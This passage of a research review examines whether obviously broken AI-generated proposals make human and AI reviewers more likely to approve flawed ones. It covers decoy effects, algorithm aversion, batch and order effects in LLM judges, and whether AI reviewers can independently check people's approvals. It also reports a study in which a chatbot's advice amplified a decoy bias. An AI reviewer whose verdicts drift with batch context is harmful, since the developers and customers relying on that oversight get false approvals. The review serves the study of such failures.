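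The study also found that a wine gained more when it beat a larger share of the others. This result is the most relevant to AI agents because they can produce many variations of one idea. If five of the seven fixes on the screen are poor retry versions, a reviewer may be more likely to choose the best retry version than if only one were poor.

Devine and colleagues had no direct record of what was on sale, so they inferred it from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. A wine that nobody bought would be the purest decoy, but it would never appear in their data. The wines also weren't assigned to shops at random, and shops with different selections may have customers with different tastes.

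Rafai and colleagues ran an experiment on a flight comparison website, with 146,851 searches in which a suitable decoy was available. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest flight above the full list. Some users also saw a third highlighted flight, the decoy, which was worse than one of these two. For example, it might be more expensive than the cheapest flight and no faster, but still cheaper than the fastest.

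The third flight made no detectable difference. About 17% of users chose a flight from the site with or without it. When the site highlighted a decoy, about 2% chose the flight it was meant to help, and about 2% chose the rival. The researchers then split the searches in two by each of six characteristics, such as device and price. They found a small effect only when departure was more than four weeks away, which could easily be luck given how many tests they ran.

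One reason may be that users could already find the decoy in the full list of about 38 flights, so highlighting it was a weaker change than adding a new option. Users could also ignore the highlighted flights or leave the site, whereas Eickhoff's workers had to put one of three documents first.

A trial on a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly fee seems to contradict the flight result, but its estimates are hard to believe. Kato and colleagues emailed randomly chosen artists to suggest adding a decoy, a more expensive plan with no extra rewards. They report that the decoy raised sales by 5.7% for artists with middling sales. But the estimate behind that figure is a rise of 5.75 in the *logarithm* of sales, which would mean that sales grew about 300-fold. Only 4.4% of the artists who got the email added a decoy, so the trial probably had too little information to measure the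 decoy's effect.

Decoys can also make people doubt whoever supplied the options. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* (Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt, 2023) reports experiments on a film recommendation site. When everyone got the same recommendations, the usual decoy effect appeared. But when the recommendations were personalized, adding a decoy lowered demand for the target, and more people bought nothing. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to lower trust. People expect a personalized recommendation to suit them, so an obviously poor one suggests that the system doesn't work well.

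An AI agent's proposals are more like personal recommendations, since the agent writes them for one request in one codebase. A developer who sees a terrible fix on the list may doubt the agent's other fixes and reject them all. This would work against the decoy effect, but only if the developer is free to reject everything. If the developer has to choose one, lower trust in the agent affects both remaining fixes and may not change which one the developer picks.

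### When an AI recommends the target

A developer who can't decide between three fixes may ask a chatbot which is best. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested whether this sort of advice reduces the decoy effect. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, is a research company that began as a unit of the British government. In August 2025, it gave several decision problems to 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One problem offered three magazine subscriptions:

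- Online only, for $59
- Print only, for $125 (the decoy, which half the participants didn't see)
- Print and online, for $125 (the target)

In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Dan Ariely asked his students to choose a subscription. According to Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, 84% chose the combined subscription when the print-only option was on the list, and only 32% did when it wasn't.

In BIT's group without AI, adding the decoy lowered the share who chose the online subscription by about 10 percentage points but didn't raise the share who chose the target. The lost choices apparently went to the decoy itself, a print-only subscription that cost the same as the target and offered less. This is another failure to replicate the decoy effect, and it may mean that some participants didn't read the options carefully.

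AI advice strengthened the bias, although BIT had expected it to weaken it. Among people who had to send at least one message to a chatbot before answering, the decoy lowered the share who chose the online subscription by about 30 points, three times as much as without AI. The drop was about 18 points among people who could use the chatbot but didn't have to. Among people whose chatbot asked questions instead of recommending an answer, the drop was about 17 points, which wasn't clearly different from the result without AI.

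BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest a reason. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that it pushes people towards the target, and then recommend the target anyway as the most logical choice. When the decoy was absent, the chatbot could treat the expensive subscription as a sales trick and steer people towards the cheap one. So the decoy may have changed the chatbot's advice more than it changed anyone's own judgement. (Whether language models are themselves prone to decoys is the subject of a later section.)

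The size of this effect is uncertain. Many people gave up when they had to use the chatbot, so only 70% of that group finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this difference in completion rates could have produced much of the result or even reversed its direction. The main analysis also counted how many people stopped choosing the cheap option, which may include some who chose the decoy instead of the target.

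AI advice can reduce other biases. In the same trial, requiring people to use the chatbot cut the effect of money already spent on a room booking from 29 points to 16. The chatbot seems to help when the correct reasoning is simple, as it is with money that nobody can get back. It may help less when the bias looks like good reasoning, as it does when people choose an option because it beats another outright.

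### Which review tasks are exposed

The decoy effect can occur only when options compete for one choice. It can affect a developer choosing among an agent's three versions of the same fix, a manager choosing between AI-written plans, an editor picking one of several drafts, or an annotator marking the best of several answers to train a model. Of the evidence above, Eickhoff's experiment is closest to the annotator's task.

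The risk is highest when the reviewer has to pick something, has no strong preference, and sees the candidates as a table of scores. It should be lower when the reviewer reads each candidate in full and can reject all of them, or when a test exposes the fault directly. For example, if one of the tests charged an imaginary customer twice, the retry change would fail even though it is better than the clumsier version.

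Separate approvals don't meet the conditions because the changes in an ordinary queue don't compete. The four broken changes can still affect the decision on the retry change through contrast or the other mechanisms that operate in a queue, but evidence about beer and magazine subscriptions is little help in estimating how strongly.

Some tasks are in between. In a queue with a quota, a worse version of the retry change could help the original win a place. If the developer first picks the best of three fixes and then decides whether to approve it, the decoy can also influence which fix reaches the second step. Approval then depends on whether the developer examines that fix afresh or treats it as the winner.

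Even in a side-by-side set, a decoy favours whichever option it resembles, which isn't always the flawed one. A poor version of the ninety-line fix would make reviewers more likely to choose that fix, and fewer customers would pay twice. Decoys increase false approvals overall only if they resemble flawed candidates more often than sound ones. This is plausible when an agent misunderstands a problem and keeps trying the same wrong approach, because its messier attempts will then act as decoys for the tidiest one.

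## Do obviously bad AI suggestions make people more or less willing to accept the rest?

Obviously bad suggestions make people somewhat less willing to rely on the AI that produced them, which is the opposite of a contrast effect. But most of the evidence comes from people deciding whether to use an AI at all, before they see its next answer. A developer reviewing a batch judges changes that are already on the screen, and the few experiments close to that situation found little effect in either direction.

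### Why one bad proposal counts against the next

The ten changes in the developer's batch came from the same agent on the same night, so a broken one is evidence that the others may be broken too. Job candidates are different, because one applicant's weakness has no bearing on the quality of the next.

Suppose the agent has two kinds of night. In a reliable run, 90% of its changes are sound. In an unreliable run, only 50% are. If both kinds are equally likely, the chance that the first change is sound is

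0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

Now the first change turns out to be broken. A reliable run produces a bad change 10% of the time and an unreliable run 50% of the time, so an unreliable run is now five times as likely as a reliable one. The chance that the next change is sound falls to

1/6 × 0.9 + 5/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

The developer will also inspect the next change before deciding. Suppose 95% of sound changes and 20% of flawed ones look fine on inspection. The retry change looks fine. This table shows how likely a change like it is to be sound, depending on what the developer saw first.

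| Seen so far | Chance that the run is reliable | Chance that the next change is sound | Chance if it also looks fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 70% | 92% |
| One bad change | 17% | 57% | 86% |
| Two bad changes | 4% | 52% | 83% |
| Four bad changes | 0.2% | 50% | 83% |

A fall from 92% to 86% can change the right decision. If approving a flawed change does eight times as much harm as approving a sound one does good, the developer should approve only when the chance that the change is sound is above 8/9, or about 89%. They should therefore approve the retry change if it comes first, but not without further checks if it follows even one broken change. Most of the warning comes from the first broken change, and the third and fourth add almost nothing.

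The inference is weaker if the developer already knows the agent well. Someone who has seen a thousand of its changes, and knows that 70% are sound on any night, learns little from one more bad one. The inference is also weaker if the broken changes have a cause that doesn't affect the others. For example, a missing software library could stop one change from compiling, which has little to do with whether the agent understands payments.

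An agent's obvious faults can be a good sign about its other changes if the developer is unsure how visible its faults are. Suppose the agent always gets 30% of its changes wrong, and the developer thinks it equally likely that all of its faults are obvious or that only half are. A change that looks fine is then about 90% likely to be sound. After one obvious fault, this rises to 93%, because it is now more likely that all of the agent's faults are obvious. So a developer who thinks "at least I can tell when it goes wrong" may be reasoning well, although the conclusion would be false for the retry change.

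Suspicion of the agent works against contrast, so if the two were equally strong, an experiment that only counted approvals would find no effect.

### Seeing errors makes people rely on an AI less

The best-known evidence, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), predates today's AI models. It reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

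Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. They call this *algorithm aversion* and explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The model in their studies was better than the people, so avoiding it led to worse results. The same tendency would help a reviewer facing the retry change.

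More recent work suggests that people react too weakly to an AI's errors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

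Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence, used in the example above) implies. At that rate, the developer's 70% estimate would fall to about 63% after one bad change instead of 57%. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, so the change in belief did affect their behavior.

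Participants also carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they thought the AI was at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. If developers do the same, a broken change to the help pages would make them a little more suspicious of a change to the payment code. Biswas and colleagues also cite a "one bad apple" effect, found by Richardson and others, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

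In a second experiment, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn from written instructions, one, three or five of which were wrong (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

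The bids fell by 6 cents, much less than the tool's record alone would justify. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it.

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether embarrassing errors count against an AI more than understandable ones. For some participants, the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, which a person could draw easily, and for others it failed on the most complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Embarrassing errors may therefore count against an AI only about as much as understandable ones. If terrible items produce much more contrast than mediocre ones, as the recall model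 from an earlier section predicts, contrast would be most likely to outweigh suspicion when the bad proposals are terrible.

In all three experiments, participants decided whether to rely on the AI before they saw its answer. A developer who distrusts an agent can still approve a change that looks good. The study of German politicians in an earlier section shows how this can happen, since thinking about one scandal made people trust politicians in general less but each individual politician more.

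### A bad start made no difference

The timing of errors should matter if first impressions last. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and others in which people relied on a system more and made more mistakes if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when an AI got worse partway through a task, people's performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted. So a reviewer may approve several flawed proposals before noticing that the agent has changed.

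The most direct test of a bad start is the experiment by Beck and colleagues from the first section. The first three of its ten AI suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Participants saw each table of company emissions with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and marked the claim as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control which ones were wrong. The last seven tables were the same for everyone, with four false claims and three true ones in random order.

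After three false claims, people were no better at catching later errors. They rejected slightly more *true* claims, but the difference was so small that it may have been due to chance. In the two-run example above, three bad proposals should lower the chance that the next one is sound to 50%, and three good ones should raise it to 84%. People therefore had good reason to become more suspicious, but their decisions barely changed.

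Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have had firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or may have checked each claim from scratch. A third possibility is that suspicion and contrast cancelled each other out, although contrast was probably weak here because a wrong number doesn't make the next one look more accurate.

Some participants may also not have noticed the bad start, since the task apparently gave no feedback on their answers. Across the experiment, people caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. These last errors are the most like the retry change because the number itself looks fine.

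The design could also have missed a short-lived effect. In interviews, the previous candidate had far more influence than earlier ones, but the researchers averaged over all seven later tables, which would make an effect on only the fourth table hard to see. The software didn't record the order in which each person saw the tables, so nobody can check whether a false claim affected the decision on the next table.

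### Effort and attitudes mattered more

Two other things did affect which claims people accepted. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a claim as incorrect. They flagged fewer claims than people who only had to click, so they accepted more false claims but rejected fewer true ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors. The extra work made people more lenient without making them worse at telling true claims from false ones.

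The other factor was people's attitude to AI, which about 1,200 participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those with a favourable view accepted more false claims, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, according to the version that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

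Scepticism doesn't always improve accuracy. In a test with questions about art, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* found that people who did better when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. A developer who responds to four broken changes by rejecting more of the rest would catch the retry change, but would also reject good changes.

Extra effort can help if it applies to approvals as well as rejections. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal, all on one screen. Four were sound and four were flawed, including one that cited invented studies and one that misread what a result would mean. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason for every decision.

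| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 81% | 65% | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| With written reasons | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | −0.4 |

The last two columns are calculated from each group's average rates, as if each group were one reviewer. Writing reasons mostly made students better at telling sound items from flawed ones, while the extra typing in the emissions experiment only changed how readily people accepted a claim. One likely reason is that only rejections required the extra typing, so people could avoid it by accepting the claim.

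This experiment looks the most like a batch review of any in this section, and students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, which is a high rate. Many got through because students hardly checked them. Nearly a third of the students who didn't have to give reasons accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute. The results can't show whether the suggestions also affected one another, because every student saw the same mix in the same order.

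### A worse alternative beside a wrong suggestion

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, came closer to putting a bad option next to a flawed one. In their experiment, 628 people had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI recommended an exercise in each of the 14 cases and was right in ten.

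Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its reasons. Others also saw an alternative, introduced as the choice many people would make, with an explanation of why the AI's recommendation was better. In one version the alternative was a mistake people were likely to make, and in another the computer picked it at random.

Showing the alternative made people who rejected the AI's recommendation more likely to choose it than those who rejected the recommendation without seeing the alternative. The effect was about the same for the likely mistake and the random pick, so the alternative's quality hardly seemed to matter. A developer who distrusts an agent's main suggestion may likewise choose another option the agent shows, even if the best fix isn't among them.

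The four cases in which the AI was wrong are the most relevant to the retry change. In these cases, an alternative that was a likely mistake was even worse than the AI's wrong recommendation, much as a clumsier retry is worse than the original. With the alternative on the screen, 58% of people accepted the wrong recommendation, the same share as without it, so there was no sign that a worse option made the flawed one look better.

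This is evidence against a strong contrast or decoy effect, but not against a modest one, since a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation is within the margin of error. Two opposing influences could also have cancelled out. In earlier research, a second option sometimes led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, and Buçinca and colleagues left open whether it would do so here. They suggest this benefit didn't appear because participants compared two poor choices and settled for the better one.

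The alternative also wasn't obviously bad, because it was a mistake that ordinary people make and participants saw it labeled as popular. The groups also saw different kinds of explanation, so the alternative wasn't the only difference between them.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have compared how people judge the same AI proposal when the proposals around it are obviously bad and when they are sound. Such a study may exist in the extensive research on code review and on labelling AI answers, but the closest known studies each lack at least one part of this test.

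| Experiment | Did the quality of the other AI output vary? | Could people see the proposal they were deciding on? | Was the bad output obviously bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Yes, in the first three claims | Yes | Mostly not |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Partly, by adding a worse alternative | Yes | No |
| Tao and colleagues | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| Anthis and colleagues | Yes, with one, three or five errors in ten | No | Yes, from the finished diagram |
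| Biswas and colleagues | Yes, between tasks | No | Yes, from the correct answer |

The last column matters because how bad a proposal is may affect suspicion and contrast differently. Any fault a reviewer notices can raise suspicion, but a bad proposal probably makes the others look better only if it is much worse than they are. The experiments in which people judged a visible proposal used mostly subtle errors, so they tested contrast where it should be weakest.

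It is also unknown how much a shared source protects reviewers. If the developer believed that four different agents had written the four broken changes, those changes would be poor evidence about the agent that wrote the retry change, but they could still make the retry change look good by comparison. Teams that collect proposals from several models in one queue may therefore be less suspicious of the remaining proposals after seeing bad ones, without being any less affected by the contrast.

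The participants were students and online workers, and few were affected by the results of what they accepted. A developer who will be on call when the payments fail has more reason than they did to be suspicious after seeing four broken changes. The developer also has more to read, and may have only a few minutes for each change.

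## Do AI reviewers show the same effects?

AI reviewers show the same effects when they judge several proposals in one prompt or conversation. The verdict on each proposal then depends partly on the others, and the clearest results suggest that a proposal does better after a bad one. Giving the AI reviewer each proposal in a separate prompt avoids this.

The company that He and colleagues studied already leaves much of its code review to AI. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) describes a similar use in research funding, where an AI reviewer selects promising grant proposals before a human panel reads any. If the order of the batch affects the AI reviewer's verdicts, it also affects which proposals the panel sees. A team could also ask an AI reviewer for a second opinion on the developer's decisions, but that opinion is less useful if the same four broken changes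 have swayed both reviewers.

### More acceptances after a rejection

Li and Ding had three language models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. This gap of 6.4 percentage points is about the same as the one among the German study-grant interviewers.

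Some of this gap may be simple arithmetic. Because every batch contained the same proposals, an acceptance uses up one of the better ones and leaves slightly weaker ones to come. If Gemini had always given each proposal the same verdict, this alone would have produced a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. It probably can't explain the whole gap, since the 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that allows for each proposal's quality, and there too an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely for all three language models. They differed in how far back the influence reached:

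| Model | Proposals accepted | Earlier verdicts with a clear influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | The last one |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | The last one and the third-last |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | Each of the last three |

For Claude, the most recent verdict had about three times as much influence as either of the two before it. In the fitted model, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 26% chance after an acceptance, all else being equal. For Gemini, the chance would fall to 37%. The raw gap in acceptance rates is smaller, partly because some batches were judged more leniently throughout, which makes acceptances cluster.

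Being first in a batch mattered even more for Claude. Based on the fitted figures, it would accept the first of six equally good proposals 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the later ones a little over half the time.

These results don't show whether the models were comparing proposals. Li and Ding tested the influence of the previous verdict, not of the previous proposal's quality, so something like the gambler's fallacy or an informal quota could produce the same pattern. They also had no record of which proposals deserved acceptance, so it's unknown how many of the extra acceptances were false approvals.

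### A study that seems to find the opposite

Temkit (2026) reports in *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") that models' verdicts drift *towards* earlier ones by about five points. The study used 84,088 calls to 12 models, which answered yes or no to whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy.

The models judged each item either alone or after a history of 5 to 50 earlier items with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were correct, so a mostly-"no" history consisted mainly of clearly bad items. For code, this is close to the developer's batch, where one more change has to be judged after a run of obviously bad ones, each rejected.

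However, AMEL's text and its formula disagree about the direction of the drift. The formula is

bias score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer alone)

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. A positive score should therefore mean that the model moved towards a one-sided history, and a negative score that it moved away from one.

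| History | Average score | Change in approvals, by the formula | Change in approvals, by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | Up 11 points | Down |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | Up 10 points | Down |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | Up 5 points | Up slightly |

The headline figure of five points is the average of these three scores. The target answer isn't the same in all three, so the average doesn't measure a drift in any one direction.

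The raw data support the formula. Temkit lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times when it saw them alone and approved all ten times after a mostly-"no" history. These most extreme cases each have a score of −1, so a negative score after a mostly-"no" history must mean more approvals. In a separate test on 21 code samples, the average probability of a "yes" was 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama 3.2 when they saw each sample alone. Both averages rose after mostly-"no" histories and after mostly-"yes" histories.

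If the formula is right, approvals rose by about 6 points more after mostly bad items than after mostly good ones. That difference corresponds to Δ in the first section, and its sign is consistent with a contrast effect. For borderline items, Temkit's fitted averages imply that approvals rose by 21 points after mostly bad items and by 4 after mostly good ones. If the text is right instead, Δ is about −17 points overall, and AI reviewers become much stricter after bad items. Temkit has published the responses, so anyone could count the approvals to find out which is right.

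Even when the results are interpreted using the formula, contrast explains only part of the effect, because an evenly split history raised approvals almost as much as a mostly-"no" one. Seeing any earlier judgements seems to change how these models answer. A history of trivia questions affected code review much less in the two models Temkit tested.

Some of the findings don't depend on the sign. The history changed the majority verdict in 15% of comparisons overall and in 29% of those about code. Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty, so a short batch offers little protection. The scores were also about three times as far from zero when the model was most uncertain about an item as when it always gave the same answer. The retry change could be one of these uncertain items, if the AI reviewer detects the missing safeguard but has no information about how the bank handles repeated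 requests.

### How both results could be true

Even if AMEL's text is right, the two studies might not conflict. Li and Ding's models saw a mixture of acceptances and rejections, while Temkit's histories were mostly one-sided. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so nine rejections out of ten could make the next verdict more likely to be "no", while a mixed sequence would not.

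Li and Ding's models also produced their own verdicts, whereas Temkit supplied the earlier answers. A model may treat a verdict it has just given differently from one that someone else wrote for it. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) edited smaller models' answers partway through a batch to see what influenced later decisions. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. So the models reacted to both the texts and their earlier verdicts, although these figures don't show which way the decisions shifted.

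The previous item and the whole history could also have opposite effects, as the last face and the last rating did for Huang and colleagues' participants. Temkit found that five one-sided answers among fifty had the same effect whether they came at the start, at the end or spread throughout, which suggests that the models respond to the history as a whole. Li and Ding looked at the last few verdicts and treated each batch's general leniency as a separate influence, so a drift across a whole batch would mostly have been counted as leniency.

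Temkit also tested whether mixing good and bad items helps. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers still visible. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit suggests that the models' own answers reinforced each other, but concedes that the clearly bad items at the end should have got a "no" anyway.

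That rise disappeared when the good and bad items alternated. But the average verdict then differed by about 12 points from the verdicts on the same items judged alone, compared with 1.5 points in the sorted order, where shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Temkit recommends mixing when separate conversations are too expensive, but this test gives little reason to think mixing brings verdicts closer to those the items would get alone.

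### Early documents and decoys in older models

The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they directly varied the quality of the neighbouring items. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* gave batches of documents to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant. The remaining documents were fairly relevant and were the same in both conditions. The models usually scored these higher when they followed irrelevant documents, as people had in Scholer's experiment.

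The larger Llama model was an exception. It showed the effect in the shortest batches, no clear effect in longer ones, and a weak reverse effect in the longest. Like many of the essay experiments, this one can't show whether the bad items or the good ones caused the difference.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to act like people with particular personalities. An emotionally stable personality reduced it in six of eight set-ups for each of the three models they tested. A highly agreeable one reduced it in all eight for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. Even a useless instruction would appear to reduce the effect in about half the set-ups by chance, so six out of eight is weak evidence. The researchers didn't test whether the scores became more accurate, which matters more than whether they became steadier.

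Language models have also shown decoy effects. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire one of two candidates for each of six jobs. For example, one nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the other had six and three, respectively. Adding a third nurse with two and five years, less than the first in both areas, made the first more likely to get the job. The same happened for every job except mechanical engineer with GPT-4, and warning the models about the decoy effect didn't remove the bias.

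A candidate who was worse than *both* of the others had little influence, so code that doesn't compile probably wouldn't act as a decoy for an AI reviewer either. Each candidate's description also included little more than two qualifications, given as years of experience or a degree, which is closer to the rows of numbers that tend to produce the decoy effect in people than to real code.

A newer experiment, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), found no decoy effect in Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. Jev had to choose between the correct label for a short text, such as a customer's question to a bank, and the most tempting wrong label. Adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability away from the wrong one and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. By the same pattern,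 adding a second version of the retry change would draw support away from the first. But the experiment was a weak test for decoys, because the added labels were similar to the wrong one, not worse versions of it.

### What newer models show

Xie and Alanwar measured how often a model's decision about an item changes when the item appears in a different batch. The models rated how harmful online comments were and graded students' short answers, 25 at a time. A new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions for five small models and 6–15% for four larger ones. Trivial prompt edits, such as rewording the instructions, changed far fewer. One small model marked a correct science answer as correct when graded alone, but as only partly correct in two of three batches, each time with high confidence.

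Accuracy hardly changed, because some verdicts got better while others got worse. The effect was also small on an easy task: a new batch changed only 3–4% of decisions about whether a customer review was favourable. Much of the difference came from item order and position, and less from which items were in the batch. These tests grouped items at random, so they don't show whether bad neighbours in particular raise approvals. In an earlier test on Chinese online comments, the researchers placed borderline comments among either harmless or harmful ones. The neighbours affected the verdicts of five of the six models, but Xie and Alanwar don't say whether harmful neighbours made the models more lenient or stricter.

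*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar instability when models chose which studies to include in a research review. Judging studies in batches instead of alone changed between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, depending on the review. In one review, batching changed 101 decisions from "exclude" to "include", and only 29 of those changes were correct, although the overall score improved. Most studies in this kind of search are irrelevant, so contrast with them could explain the extra inclusions, but so could other effects of batching.

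*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges that check an answer against a list of criteria. Putting all the criteria in one prompt made the smaller judge more likely to mark a criterion as met, but affected the stronger judge much less.

The effect generally seems smaller in larger models, but it hasn't disappeared. In AMEL, the average score was about a third as large for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4.1 Nano. No published test seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Li and Ding used their providers' smaller, cheaper models.

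### Can an AI reviewer check a person's decisions?

Suppose the developer and an AI reviewer each approve the retry change 30% of the time when they see it among sound changes and 40% of the time when they see it among broken ones. The team merges it only if both approve. If their decisions are otherwise unrelated, the team merges it 9% of the time when it appears among sound changes and 16% of the time when it appears among broken ones. If the AI reviewer instead sees the retry change alone and approves it 30% of the time, the 16% falls to 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second reviewer who reads the same batch is a poor check on context effects.

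Shuffling the batch and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar found that a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch left more than half of the disagreement between batches. Even a vote over fifteen different batches differed from the model's decision on the item alone for 8–18% of items. They recommend one item per prompt when the decision is difficult, and note that reusing the stored instructions avoids most of the extra cost.

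The AI reviewer also shouldn't see the developer's verdict before giving its own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that seeing an earlier score shifted the scores given by seven of eight models. The effect was weakest in code review.

Reviewing each proposal in a separate prompt keeps the rest of the batch from affecting the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. When the batch vote and the single verdict disagreed in Xie and Alanwar's tests, the batch vote matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. An AI reviewer that sees only the retry change also can't use the four broken changes as evidence that the agent's work that night is unreliable. And it may miss the double charge for the same reason as the developer, because the code is tidy and the tests pass.

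Putting each proposal in a separate prompt works better for approvals than for choosing between alternatives. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the other options no longer influenced its answers, but it picked the correct option 8.7 points less often than when it compared them directly.

An AI reviewer can therefore be an independent check on a person's context effects if it judges each proposal alone and doesn't see the person's decision. No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding such a reviewer reduces false approvals in a real queue.

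## How can the effect be measured in a working review queue, and how much would it matter?

A team can measure the effect by planting proposals with known faults in its queue and comparing how often reviewers approve the same faulty proposal after bad, average and good ones. Until someone does this, we can only use invented numbers to illustrate how much the effect might matter. In the simple model below, a modest contrast effect adds between one and two false approvals per hundred proposals, or fewer if only some proposals follow a bad one.

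### What a modest shift would cost

Suppose the quality a reviewer perceives follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for flawed proposals and on 1.5 for sound ones. If the reviewer approves every proposal that looks better than 1, they approve 15.9% of the flawed proposals and 69.1% of the sound ones. If contrast makes every proposal look 0.25 better, these figures rise to 22.7% and 77.3%.

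The table shows what this means for 100 proposals, 20 of them flawed. The 100 do not include the obviously broken proposals that cause the shift.

| Shift in perceived quality | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | False approvals | Sound approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 3.2 | 55.3 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 72.6% | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 22.7% | 77.3% | 4.5 | 61.9 |
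| 0.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 6.2 | 67.3 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to real code review. In the interviews, a change of one standard deviation in the previous candidate's quality moved the next rating by about 0.1. Code that doesn't compile may be several standard deviations below ordinary work, so an effect of 0.25 is plausible. However, the interviews included no candidates that weak.

The table also assumes that the shift applies to every proposal. If only one in four follows a broken proposal, and only the immediately preceding proposal affects the reviewer's judgment, a shift of 0.25 adds 0.3 false approvals instead of 1.4. Adding 20 flawed proposals would add 3.2 false approvals without any contrast. So when an agent starts producing more broken changes, extra subtle faults may cause more false approvals than contrast does.

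The shift also leads the reviewer to approve 6.6 more sound proposals, or nearly five for each extra false approval. That might be a good trade for changes to the help pages, but not for changes that can charge customers twice.

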